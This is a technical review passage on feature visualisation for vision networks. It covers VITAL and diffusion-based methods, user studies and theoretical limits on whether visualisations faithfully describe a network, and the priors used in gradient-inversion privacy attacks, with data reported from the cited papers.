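### VITAL: matching the activations of chosen photographs

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, matches the full set of activations, because a mean and a variance poorly describe a channel that is inactive almost everywhere and very active in a few places. It also chooses its reference photographs to suit the target. For a class, it uses 50 random training photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, it uses the 50 photograph patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph.

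Suppose a channel has only four positions. The current image gives the activations 5, 0, 2 and 1, and a reference photograph gives 0, 3, 1 and 0. The program sorts both lists and pairs the largest value with the largest, the second with the second, and so on. The 5 gets a target of 3, the 2 a target of 1, and the other two a target of 0. The loss is the average squared difference, here (4 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. With several references, the program sorts each reference's activations, then averages the sorted lists. It adds up the losses over all channels and a few layers, and backpropagates the total to the pixels.

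This loss discourages repetition, which a TV penalty can't do. If an image contains a dog's eye in twenty places, a channel that detects eyes has twenty high values where a photograph has perhaps two, and the loss pushes the rest down. However, sorting discards the positions, so the loss controls how much of each pattern appears but not where, except through layers whose units cover large regions. This probably explains why VITAL does poorly on complex arrangements, such as an ambulance or a vacuum cleaner.

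The references for a hidden unit that detects animals' ears may be full of grass, and matching their activations would put grass in the picture. For hidden units, the program therefore multiplies every activation by a relevance score before sorting. It calculates the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the target unit and divides its activation among the units that contributed to it, layer by layer. In one example, a channel was highly active on the background but had little relevance to the ear unit, so the weighting kept the background out of the picture.

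The complete loss is the sorted-matching loss plus α₁ TV(x) + α₂ ‖x‖. Görgün and colleagues set both weights to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for hidden units and 10⁻⁵ for class pictures with relevance weighting. They list no weights for ordinary class pictures, where the smoothness prior may have been unnecessary. In their ablation, judged by eye, the two terms reduced noise and small artefacts in hidden-unit pictures.

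### How VITAL scored

The table compares VITAL with DeepInversion and with MACO, which fixes an image's spectrum to that of an average photograph. Accuracy is how often the network under study assigned an image to the intended class. Lower FID scores are better, and all of them use ResNet50 features, so they are comparable.

| Network | Accuracy, MACO / DeepInversion / VITAL | FID, MACO / DeepInversion / VITAL |
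|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29% / 100% / 100% | 361 / 36 / 59 |
| DenseNet121 | 9% / 100% / 100% | 419 / 93 / 79 |
| ConvNeXt | 66% / – / 100% | 370 / – / 89 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44% / – / 100% | 372 / – / 128 |
| ViT-L-32 | 25% / – / 90% | 281 / – / 174 |

VITAL clearly beat MACO on every network, but DeepInversion had a better FID than VITAL on ResNet50. The gap between these two learned priors was wider on CLIP, which recognised 67 per cent of VITAL's ResNet50 pictures and 30 per cent of DeepInversion's, compared with 69 per cent of real photographs. But VITAL could draw on photographs of the class, which helps with both FID and CLIP.

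In the first of two user studies, 58 people rated how well class pictures matched a given word and how well hidden-unit pictures matched photographs that excite the unit. They also described further class pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The free descriptions are the best evidence of legibility because participants had no hint of the answer. Descriptions of even VITAL's worst 5 per cent of pictures had a similarity of nearly 0.5 to the true class, compared with about 0.25 for the other methods. The hidden-unit ratings are less persuasive because VITAL builds those pictures from photographs that excite the unit.

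The second study asked 42 people to use the pictures to predict how units would respond. For hidden units, they were right 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the Fourier method. For classes, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100 per cent and MACO 93 per cent, so close to the maximum that the methods are hard to compare. The study covered only four classes and nine hidden units.

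### Whether it still tests the network

VITAL's loss has no term for the target's activation. For an ordinary class picture, it uses the class label to choose photographs and then matches their activations in layers before the output, so the class unit's weights don't affect the result. Swapping the weights of the "zebra" and "toaster" units, for example, would leave the zebra picture unchanged.

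VITAL's accuracy scores are therefore a real test, because they show that the class unit responds to pictures made without using it. They do not show which parts of the pictures it responds to. Görgün and colleagues also mixed photographs from other classes into the references. With 20 of these, the pictures changed enough that CLIP's recognition rate fell from 67 to 47 per cent, but the network still put 99.9 per cent of them in the intended class.

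Relevance weighting makes the picture depend on the class unit again, but can make it harder for people to interpret. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted picture showed only the cap and the colour of the spores, not the stem. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning, and they left the weighting out of their main class pictures. Much of what makes those pictures legible therefore comes from parts that the class unit may not use.

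The hidden-unit pictures are better evidence, because the unit's activation selects the references and its connections determine the relevance scores. In about 56 per cent of comparisons across 90 units, VITAL's pictures activated the unit more than its 50 strongest photographs did. The Fourier method and MACO reached only 31 and 26 per cent, although both maximise activation directly. Still, if nearly all the references show the same irrelevant object, only the relevance scores can keep that object out of the picture.

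### Writing a prompt for a diffusion model

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written prompt. In DiffExplainer, the method of Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, the program optimises the numbers that represent the prompt, t, so that the resulting images excite a unit:

maximise the average of a(G(t, z)) over random noise z.

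The method samples new noise at every step so that the prompt works for many images rather than one. It has no separate smoothness term because the diffusion model already produces smooth, photograph-like images.

The optimised numbers need not correspond to any words, so *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the prompt to real words. A language model, BERT, fills the blanks in a sentence, and the program adjusts a set of numbers placed before the sentence to change which words BERT chooses. The gradient that reached these numbers through the classifier and the diffusion model was too weak, so the program also steers BERT towards the words that have given the best activations so far. This raised the share of images that activated the intended class from 12 to 75 per cent.

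The DEXTER paper compares its optimised prompts with prompts that only name the class. In 15 classes for which the classifier relied on the object itself, the class name worked for 86 per cent of images and DEXTER's prompt for 88 per cent. In 15 classes for which it relied on surroundings or other incidental features, the class name worked for 43 per cent and DEXTER's prompt for 63 per cent. The diffusion model's knowledge of the name was therefore almost enough for ordinary classes, and the optimisation mattered mainly where the classifier had learned something unexpected. For example, none of the five most important hidden features for "dog sled" showed a sled.

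Texture is hard to specify in words, so a unit that responds to a particular weave may have no good prompt. When 100 people compared pictures from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with the regions a classifier attended to, they more often matched DEXTER's by meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's by shape, texture and colour.

### Tilting the distribution of photographs

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* removes the prompt and treats the problem as one of probability. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of a feature. The aim is a new distribution q that has a chosen average activation but otherwise stays as close to p as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) under q. The solution is

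q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z,

where β sets the strength and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90 per cent of photographs have an activation of 0, 9 per cent have 1, and 1 per cent have 2. With β = 3, the shares become 13, 27 and 60 per cent.

The paper's method, EnergyDPS, draws approximate samples from q with a diffusion model. At each denoising step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished image, computes the feature's activation on that estimate, and moves the noisy image slightly in the direction that increases the activation.

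The same framework leads to a criticism of hand-made regularisers. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) in effect substitutes exp(−λR(x)) for p, so the image reflects both what activates the feature and what R penalises least. The paper gives excessive smoothing under TV as an example. Like Chambolle and colleagues, it also warns that the most probable image may be very unlike a typical one.

The criticism that a regulariser biases the picture is correct, and it also applies to EnergyDPS, because a diffusion model is another substitute for p. Its biases are harder to list than those of a TV penalty. The paper acknowledges that a natural-image prior can favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence that the network being studied relies on.

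It tested 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, tuning each method to reach a similar activation. On a scale from 1 to 4, four people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92 for clarity, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. EnergyDPS also did best on two automatic measures of image quality, though only narrowly on one. Its images were therefore more legible at about the same activation, but these results do not measure faithfulness.

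### A body around an ear

Görgün and colleagues point out the main drawback of generative priors, which is that it is unclear which parts of a picture come from the network and which from the generator. For example, if a unit detects only dogs' ears and the generator was trained on whole dogs, the picture shows a whole dog because the generator can hardly draw an ear without one. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the unit detects dogs.

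The tilting formula shows that this would happen even with a perfect model of photographs. Suppose that 95 of every 100 photographs with a dog's ear also show the dog's body, and that the unit responds equally to all 100. Tilting multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so 95 per cent of the sampled ears still come with a body. If the body lowered the activation by 0.5, about 81 per cent would still have one at β = 3. A TV penalty instead favours leaving the body out, because a body adds edges, which raise the penalty without raising the activation.

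In an example from Pennisi and colleagues, the 2016 generator drew bees for CaffeNet's "bee" output, while DiffExplainer drew only flowers. They conclude that the classifier has learned to associate bees with flowers, and that the generator's images did not show this because it could only draw what its training photographs contained. But the diffusion model also learned from photographs, and they acknowledge that their optimisation sometimes gets stuck and gives unclear images. If both pictures strongly excite the unit, the prior determined which one the researcher saw.

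*A Distributional View* describes an even clearer case, in which the researchers guided images using both a feature's activation and the images' match to a caption. As they increased the caption's influence, the pictures changed completely, but the activation stayed between about 16 and 18. The paper uses this result to criticise methods that add a second objective, but it also shows that very different pictures can fit a feature almost equally well, so something other than the feature must determine which picture results.

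### The defenders' reply

Nguyen and colleagues anticipated this objection to their generator. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and an altered copy of each class. To make the copies, they cut every photograph into quarters and shuffled the quarters for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. The generator had been trained only on normal photographs, yet for the altered classes it produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail. For the ordinary classes, it mostly produced coherent objects with normal colours.

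The experiment shows that a learned prior does not force every picture to look like a normal photograph. However, the units tested had to distinguish altered images from ordinary ones, so the alterations affected their activations. The experiment did not include a unit such as an ear detector that responds the same way whether or not a body is present. Such a unit would give the optimiser no reason to remove the body.

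In a closer case from the survey, the researchers used the generator to find images that a captioning network would caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". They got branches and trees with no birds, although photographs that fit this caption would contain a bird. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network's caption still included it. The generator had left out something that usually accompanies branches, and its images correctly revealed a fault in the network.

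Carnemolla and colleagues offer a similar defence of DEXTER. They started the prompt with a misleading word, such as "lion" when the target was "tiger", and DEXTER still found features of the right class. This shows that the result does not depend much on the starting prompt. The test does not address the diffusion model's tendency to complete animals, which was the same in every run.

These replies show that a strong response from the network can override a learned prior, but the prior still fills in the parts of the picture that don't affect the unit's response. Based on the tilting formula, one way to detect this is to draw samples with β = 0 as well and compare only the samples that contain an ear. If bodies are equally common in both sets, there is no evidence that the unit responds to them, even if the pictures clearly show a dog.

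## Checking whether the picture describes the network

A prior can determine the parts of a picture that do not affect the unit, so a researcher has to check the picture against the network's ordinary behaviour. A high activation and a readable picture are the easiest results to get, but neither shows that the picture describes the network accurately.

A high activation shows only that an image fits the target it was optimised for, and even the static that Nguyen and colleagues optimised for "bell pepper" reached one. *Probing the Probes* gives a related example with concept vectors, which come from probes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell from a layer's activations whether an image contains, say, a horse. Across 148 concepts, ordinary probes were right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers then trained probes without any images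 of the concept, using only images that the first probe had mistaken for it. These probes were still right 74 per cent of the time, so they must have learned things that tend to accompany the concept. An image optimised for an ordinary probe could reach a high activation by showing those things instead of the concept itself.

A readable picture shows only that people can name something in it. *Probing the Probes* warns of confirmation bias, since someone who has trained a probe to find horses may too readily assume that it has learned to. The 13 people who preferred smoothed inversions were judging how easy the pictures were to understand, not what the network would do. A better test of whether a picture shows what drives a unit is whether someone who has studied it can predict which new photographs will excite the unit.

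### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran this test in a laboratory for *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The 18 reference images were either all optimised or all photographs.

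In the first experiment, 10 people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without reference images they were close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs, and 3.7 seconds faster on average. In the second, 23 people judged other channels, and the gap was wider, with 72 per cent right for optimised images and 91 per cent for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels chosen for their clear pictures were not significantly easier to judge.

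The optimised images came from the Fourier recipe in *Feature Visualization*, plus a term that makes the nine images differ from each other. The experiment therefore did not test TV or blur. Borowski and colleagues also note that they designed the task to get the best possible performance and took the two photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's activations.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that these pictures are meant to explain how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good reply if the aim is prediction, but people can predict well without knowing whether a channel is excited by a bird or by the branch it sits on. Optimised images are supposed to show which one excites the channel.

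### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim directly. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, placing a square patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. If the unit responds to a dog's eyes, for example, covering the eyes should reduce its activation more than covering the grass.

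The study involved 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers, and tested 18 units of InceptionV1 with the same image prior as before. Fifty crowdworkers took part in each of five conditions. They were right 67 per cent of the time with optimised images and 66 to 67 per cent of the time with three kinds of reference images based partly or wholly on photographs. With no reference images, they were still right 60 per cent of the time.

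*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from 2026, measures an explanation's usefulness as accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. The optimised images raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. A person who always chose the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63 per cent without any information about the unit. The two researchers did only slightly better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

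The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. This probably made the task harder in every condition, but it would not explain why optimised images did no better than photographs. A different prior may help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the 174 people who predicted better with MACO than with the Fourier method did this same task, but only for units in the output layer.

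### Newer and larger networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether networks later than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, are easier to understand. It repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 people. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80 per cent for all the networks, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets improved it.

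Optimised images were less helpful than photographs for all seven convolutional networks. The researchers did not make any for the two transformers because the available method relied on a step they could not justify. Optimised images were much more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary version, but still far less helpful than photographs.

The pictures again came from the method in *Feature Visualization*, but with settings adjusted for each unit. The program made the images as varied as possible while keeping their activations at least as high as those of the photographs that activated the unit most. The pictures therefore fit the units very well, but people still learned less from them than from photographs.

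The task was also easier because it used the most extreme test photographs. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced these with photographs near the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimised images. People had learned something about what activates a unit most, but little about how it responds otherwise. The researchers acknowledge that they studied single units, and that a network may spread one feature over many of them.

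### A flaw in the task and a replacement

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can partly solve the two-photograph task by elimination, rejecting the photograph that resembles the weakly activating references. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Without elimination, accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent, but 62 people scored 60.0 per cent on a ResNet-50 and 46 people scored 53.6 per cent on the transformer ViT-B/32.

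Relative to its baseline, the transformer did better than the ResNet-50, scoring about 26 points above it compared with 23, although the ResNet-50 had the higher raw score, 83 per cent to 80. Elimination may also have favoured photographs over optimised images, since two photographs are easier to compare. But that can't fully explain the photographs' advantage, because when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and nothing else, photographs still gave the higher score, 73 per cent to about 65.

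Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks. In one, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond, and in the other they described the feature in words. The researchers analysed answers from 377 people about six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the networks scored between 71 and 86 on the clicking task. DINOv2 had the lowest score, but people were more confident in their descriptions of its features than in those for any other network. So people's confidence that they have understood a picture is poor evidence that the picture is faithful to the network.

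Participants saw a MACO picture, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the scores don't show what the MACO picture contributed. The user studies by Görgün and colleagues separated the methods, but VITAL builds its pictures from photographs. None of these prediction studies tested a TV penalty or a blur, so how much either prior helps people predict a unit's responses is still unknown.

### Do pictures and photographs take the same path?

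People might fail at these tasks because they misread a good picture. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, devised a check that does not depend on people. If a picture optimised for the "cat" output explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do.

One experiment compared photographs from ten ImageNet classes with pictures made by the method from *Feature Visualization*, ten for each class. At each layer of InceptionV1, it measured the rank correlation between the activations for a picture and those for photographs of the same class. The results were rescaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the pictures scored around 0,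 so a picture of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. A low similarity score in the early layers is not a concern, because a picture may have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. The middle layers matter more, since many of their units respond to parts of objects. Part of the gap may arise because photographs of one class often share a background, and a picture that correctly leaves it out will be less similar to them. But a missing background would hardly reduce the similarity to the level of an unrelated class.

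The evidence covers one network, ten output units and one prior. Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a picture is faithful. VITAL would have an advantage on this check because it is designed to match the activations of photographs in several layers. Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone who can alter a network can make its visualisations misleading while hardly changing its ordinary behaviour, so an outside auditor should not rely on the visualisations.

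### What the highest point of a function can tell us

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable. They treat the unit as a function f that gives every image an activation. A perfect visualisation provides the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. They ask how well anyone could use this information to predict f(x) for a new image x.

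Suppose that the activations run from 0 to 1 and the image with the highest activation shows a cat. One unit that fits this description gives almost 1 to every photograph of a cat. Another gives almost 0 to all of them and responds only to images nearly identical to the optimised one. The visualisation is the same for both. Guessing 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, and any other guess is further out for one of the two units. The theorem states this in general: whatever rule a person uses to read visualisations, for every function there is another with the same visualisation for which the worst error is at least

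(f_max − f_min) / 2.

That is no better than always guessing the midpoint. A second theorem shows that there is no guarantee of predicting even whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Both results hold for neural networks trained in the usual way.

A guarantee requires strong knowledge about the function, such as a limit on how fast it changes. If the maximum activation is 1 and the activation can change by at most 0.1 for each unit of distance between images, an image 3 units from the maximum must have an activation of at least 0.7. At 8 units, the guarantee is only 0.2. Photographs are usually far from an optimised image, so this limit would have to be very strict to guarantee that they also have high activations.

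The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not contradict the experiments in which people did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training tends to produce units that people read correctly. They report what they call preliminary evidence from 84 units of InceptionV1. Units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of an optimisation were easier for people to predict, with a rank correlation of −0.36, but a measure of how straight the whole path was showed no such relation.

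In practice an optimised picture contains less information than the theorem allows, because the prior shifts the maximum and the optimiser may miss it. The most strongly activating photographs are also limited, since a few high values don't determine the rest of the function. Photographs with intermediate activations are therefore a useful addition to both.

### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

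Defenders of visualisation can accept all of this and reply that pictures are for forming hypotheses, not confirming them. Geirhos and colleagues agree, and recommend using visualisations alongside dataset examples for exploratory work. Researchers can then test a hypothesis with artificial images and analysis of the weights, as in the work on high-low frequency detectors.

The reply is sound as long as somebody tests the hypothesis. A wrong hypothesis does little harm if the researcher drops it after an afternoon's work, but readers can easily mistake a legible picture in a paper for a finding. Exploration is also a reason to use a weak prior, since a strong learned one may hide an odd feature that nobody would have guessed.

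### A checking procedure

Suppose we optimise a picture for one channel, using a TV penalty at β = 1, and it shows a wheel with a round rim and thin spokes. The obvious hypothesis is that the channel detects wheels. The channel and its numbers are invented, but the five checks would work the same way on a real channel.

To check the picture, the researcher repeats the run with a different family of prior, the Fourier method with jitter. Blur would be a poor choice because it suppresses much the same fine detail as TV. The researcher uses five random starts for each prior. All ten pictures have spokes, but the rim appears in all five TV pictures and only one of the others. A circle has the shortest outline for its area, so a TV penalty favours round shapes and may have produced the rim. For single units this check is a reasoned suggestion, although *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* compares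 priors in a similar way for inversion.

**One check is to run the same prior on a randomly initialised network.** It comes from published work on attribution maps, and *Feature Accentuation* applied it to optimised pictures. As more layers were randomised, starting from the output, the images first moved towards seemingly random targets and then stopped changing because the regularisation term dominated. To avoid this, the researcher should divide each activation by the highest value the unit reaches on photographs. In the example, 20 channels of the random network give soft round blotches without spokes, so the spokes depend on training, but the roundness may not.

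An inversion method that works correctly can produce a good picture from a random network. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) inverted an untrained VGG-19 without an image prior and got better reconstructions than from the trained network. Training makes a network discard details that don't help with classification, so an untrained network can retain more of the image. The comparison shows what training removed, and also that a recognisable inversion is not evidence that the network learned anything.

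**One check is to compare the picture's activation with that of the best photographs.** Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the photographs' activation as a minimum standard for their pictures. Here the best photograph reaches 40 and the TV picture only 31, so the picture is probably missing something. Cutting the TV weight to a third raises the activation to 43, makes the spokes thinner and fades the rim.

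A reasoned suggestion is to **smooth the finished picture and measure the drop in activation**. A blur of width 1 lowers the new picture's activation from 43 to 29, a drop of 33 per cent. The unit may be responding to the thin spokes, or faint static may have caused much of the activation. To tell these apart, the researcher blurs the nine best photographs by the same amount. Their average activation falls from 36 to 25, a drop of 31 per cent. The unit evidently uses fine detail in photographs too, which makes static a less likely explanation.

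**Scoring predictions of responses to unseen images.** The hypothesis is now that the channel responds to thin lines spreading from a point, with or without a rim. The test can follow the design of Borowski and colleagues, but with photographs from the whole range of activations. One group sees the channel's pictures, and a control group sees pictures made with the same prior from the random network. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) is a partial precedent for this control, since it included an untrained network when testing whether people could detect a channel's features. If the groups get 78 and 55 of 100 pairs right, the channel's pictures improve accuracy by 23 percentage points over the control pictures, with a standard error of about 6.5 points if the answers are independent.

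A more demanding version would also test where the unit responds. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people studied five strongly activating photographs and then rated 16 regions in each of ten new photographs as low, medium or high. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two units. A researcher working alone can write down predictions before running the network, which at least prevents them from changing the hypothesis to fit the results.

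It also helps to choose photographs on which the competing hypotheses disagree, such as dandelion heads and palm leaves, which have spreading lines but no rim, and plates and coins, which have a rim but no lines. If the channel averages 27 on the first group and 8 on the second, it is not a wheel detector, and the rim in the original picture probably came from the prior.

Other results would have led to different conclusions.

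| Check | Different result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Second prior | Spokes appear only with TV | The spokes depend on the prior, or the second optimisation failed |
| Random network | Its pictures have spokes too | The prior or the architecture can produce spokes without training |
| Best photographs | No readable picture gets above 31 | The prior removes something the unit responds to |
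| Best photographs | The picture reaches 200 | The picture is far outside the unit's usual range and may say little about photographs |
| Smoothing | The picture loses a third, the photographs almost nothing | Faint static supplies much of the picture's activation |
| Prediction | Both groups get 78 pairs right | People are using elimination or general knowledge, and the pictures add nothing |

If many of the 22 pairs that the first group got wrong include photographs of printed text that strongly activate the channel, it probably responds to text as well as to spreading lines. Optimising again, starting from a photograph of text, would show whether the first set of pictures had missed a second feature.

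## Tests where the right answer can be measured

There is no correct picture of what a unit detects to compare against, so the checks described so far are all indirect. Privacy researchers have a more direct check, because they try to reconstruct a training photograph from the traces it left in a network and can compare the result with the original. Neuroscientists optimise an image against a model of the brain, then test it outside the model by showing it to a person or an animal and measuring the response.

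### Reconstructing a photograph from its gradient

In federated learning, several users train one network together without sharing their data. Each user computes a gradient, which describes how the network's weights should change to fit that user's photographs, and sends only this gradient to a central server. The gradient has one number for each weight, whereas the gradients in activation maximisation have one for each colour channel of each pixel.

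Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, asked how much of a photograph the server could recover. The problem resembles the inversion of a layer, with the photograph's gradient g₀ in place of the layer's code:

minimise d(g(x), g₀) + α TV(x).

Here g(x) is the gradient that the image x would produce, d measures how much the two gradients differ, and α is the strength of the prior. Apart from a limit on pixel values, TV was the only image prior.

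Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, measures closeness to the original. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a PSNR of 20 means a typical error of 0.1, and every further 6 decibels halves the error. Over ten CIFAR-10 photographs, the average PSNR was 20.12 with the TV term and 19.96 without it, so TV reduced the typical error by about 2 per cent. The standard errors were 1.02 and 0.75, so ten photographs are too few to show that this benefit is real. Changing how the program compared the gradients changed the PSNR by 5 decibels.

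TV probably mattered so little because the gradient already determined most of the image. The gradient has one number for each of the ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has only 3,072 numbers. The code of AlexNet's last layer, by contrast, has fewer numbers than the image. Geiping and colleagues also prove that, in a classifier ending in a fully connected layer, the gradient reveals that layer's input. Recovering an image from its gradient is therefore easier than inverting the last convolutional layer, so the small benefit of TV here does not imply a small effect on inversions of deep layers.

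*Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) points out that two different images can produce the same gradient even in a large network, in which case no measure of fit to the gradient can distinguish them.

### When the prior matched the true image

The best TV weight varied widely. Geiping and colleagues used 0.01 for a trained ResNet and 0 for an untrained one. When an update combined several images or several training steps, they used weights between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

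Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, tried a range of weights and found that 0.01 gave the best reconstruction of a single CIFAR-10 photograph. The best weight rose to 0.05 when the user had deleted the smaller entries of the gradient, and to 0.1 when the user had blended photographs before training. This is expected of a useful prior, which should count for more when the data contain less information.

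In another defence, the user randomly flips the signs of pixel values, so the true image is no longer smooth and the ordinary TV penalty favours the wrong image. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* likewise describes TV as suited only to natural images. More specialised priors can be even harder to reuse. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that some reconstructions of medical images depended heavily on structural assumptions that do not readily carry over to natural images.

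*Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) describes each method as an assumption about which images are probable. An early method treated all images as equally probable, Geiping and colleagues assumed low total variation, and a later method combined this assumption with a size penalty and stored network statistics. Under the framework, the best answer is the image most likely to be within a given distance of the true photograph, which may not be the most probable image. If one isolated image has a probability of 10 per cent and 20 nearly identical images have 2 per cent each, the best guess is one of the 20, because together they have a probability of 40 per cent.

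*See through Gradients* (2021) added its penalties one at a time and reports that the combination of TV, size and stored statistics "immediately improves image quality". That result doesn't show how much TV contributed. The statistics can also contain information about the answer itself, which makes them more than a prior. Huang and colleagues found that the code for *Inverting Gradients* used the exact channel means and variances of the photographs to be recovered.

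They replaced these with averages over all the training data and used them as a penalty, as DeepInversion does. Reconstructions of CIFAR-10 photographs lost some detail, and a larger ImageNet photograph became unrecognisable. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* cites an earlier report that average statistics helped about as much as exact ones, so how much the averages worsen reconstructions seems to depend on the setting.

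### Better-looking reconstructions were not always closer

Geiping and colleagues compared reconstructions from a trained and an untrained ResNet. Those from the trained network looked better, but their average PSNR was 13.95, compared with 19.83 for the untrained network, so their typical error was about twice as large. Only the trained network's reconstructions used the TV penalty, so smoothing may account for part of the difference in appearance.

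On ImageNet photographs, reconstructions from trained networks shifted towards what is typical of the class. A capercaillie, a large grouse, had bluer feathers than in the photograph, and an owl had larger eyes. Some objects changed position, and a snake and a gecko appeared twice. Typical features are useful in activation maximisation because they show what the network has learned about a class, but in reconstruction they are errors, even though they may make the picture easier to recognise. A weakness of PSNR is that it severely penalises an object that is correct in every detail but slightly out of place.

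Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, tested how a reconstruction's closeness to the original relates to whether people can recognise it. They reconstructed CIFAR-100 photographs from the gradients of 14 classifiers. Five people looked at each reconstruction and tried to pick its class from a list of 20. The researchers then ranked the classifiers by how often people succeeded, and compared this ranking with the rankings from automatic measures.

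| Automatic measure | What it compares | Rank correlation with people (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | Local brightness, contrast and structure of the reconstruction and its original | 0.29 |
| LPIPS | The two images' activations in a network | 0.40 |
| FID | The whole set of reconstructions and the whole set of originals | 0.56 |

A correlation of 0.29 means that two rankings agree on about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. FID agreed best with people, although it doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original. These correlations are across classifiers rather than individual pictures, but they show that legibility and closeness to the original can differ considerably even when both have a right answer.

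A strong learned prior can widen the difference. *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) reconstructs faces with a diffusion model and suggests that this prior is "prone to hallucinate" late in the run, when it adds fine detail. Focusing on the earlier stages might make the person's broad characteristics more accurate, but would lower the image quality. The paper also predicts poor results for images unlike the diffusion model's training data. The same problem arises when a prior adds a dog's body around an ear, but here the result can be checked against the original image.

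### Why a close fit can still be wrong

Other researchers try to recover training images from a network's finished weights, with no gradient to match. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that without prior knowledge, infinitely many sets of images can fit the weights perfectly, including some arbitrarily far from the real ones. Its strongest result is for two-layer networks and assumes that the training images don't span image space.

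The proof replaces a training image x with two images, x + v and x − v, where v is a pattern and each new image has half of x's weight. Their average is x, so the fit does not change as long as the same units stay active. If v lies in a direction in which no training image has a component, the units do not respond to it, so v can be arbitrarily large.

The researchers also trained a network on 500 artificial data points, all at a distance of 1 from the origin, and started the search at various distances. The final objective was always between 330 and 332, but the recovered points were further from the real ones when the search started at a distance other than 1. The starting values were the only prior, and they largely determined how accurate the recovered points were.

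Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, found that random starting points could lead to images that looked like valid training photographs but were not in the training set. So an image can evidently fit its target and look natural without being the right one. The networks tested had at most one hidden layer, and such errors may be more or less common in larger networks.

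### Images made for the brain

An encoding model predicts how part of the brain will respond to an image. To build one, researchers show someone many pictures, record the brain's responses, pass the same pictures through a trained network, and fit a regression from the network's activations to those responses. The regression then works like an extra output layer, so activation maximisation can target that part of the brain as if it were a unit in the network.

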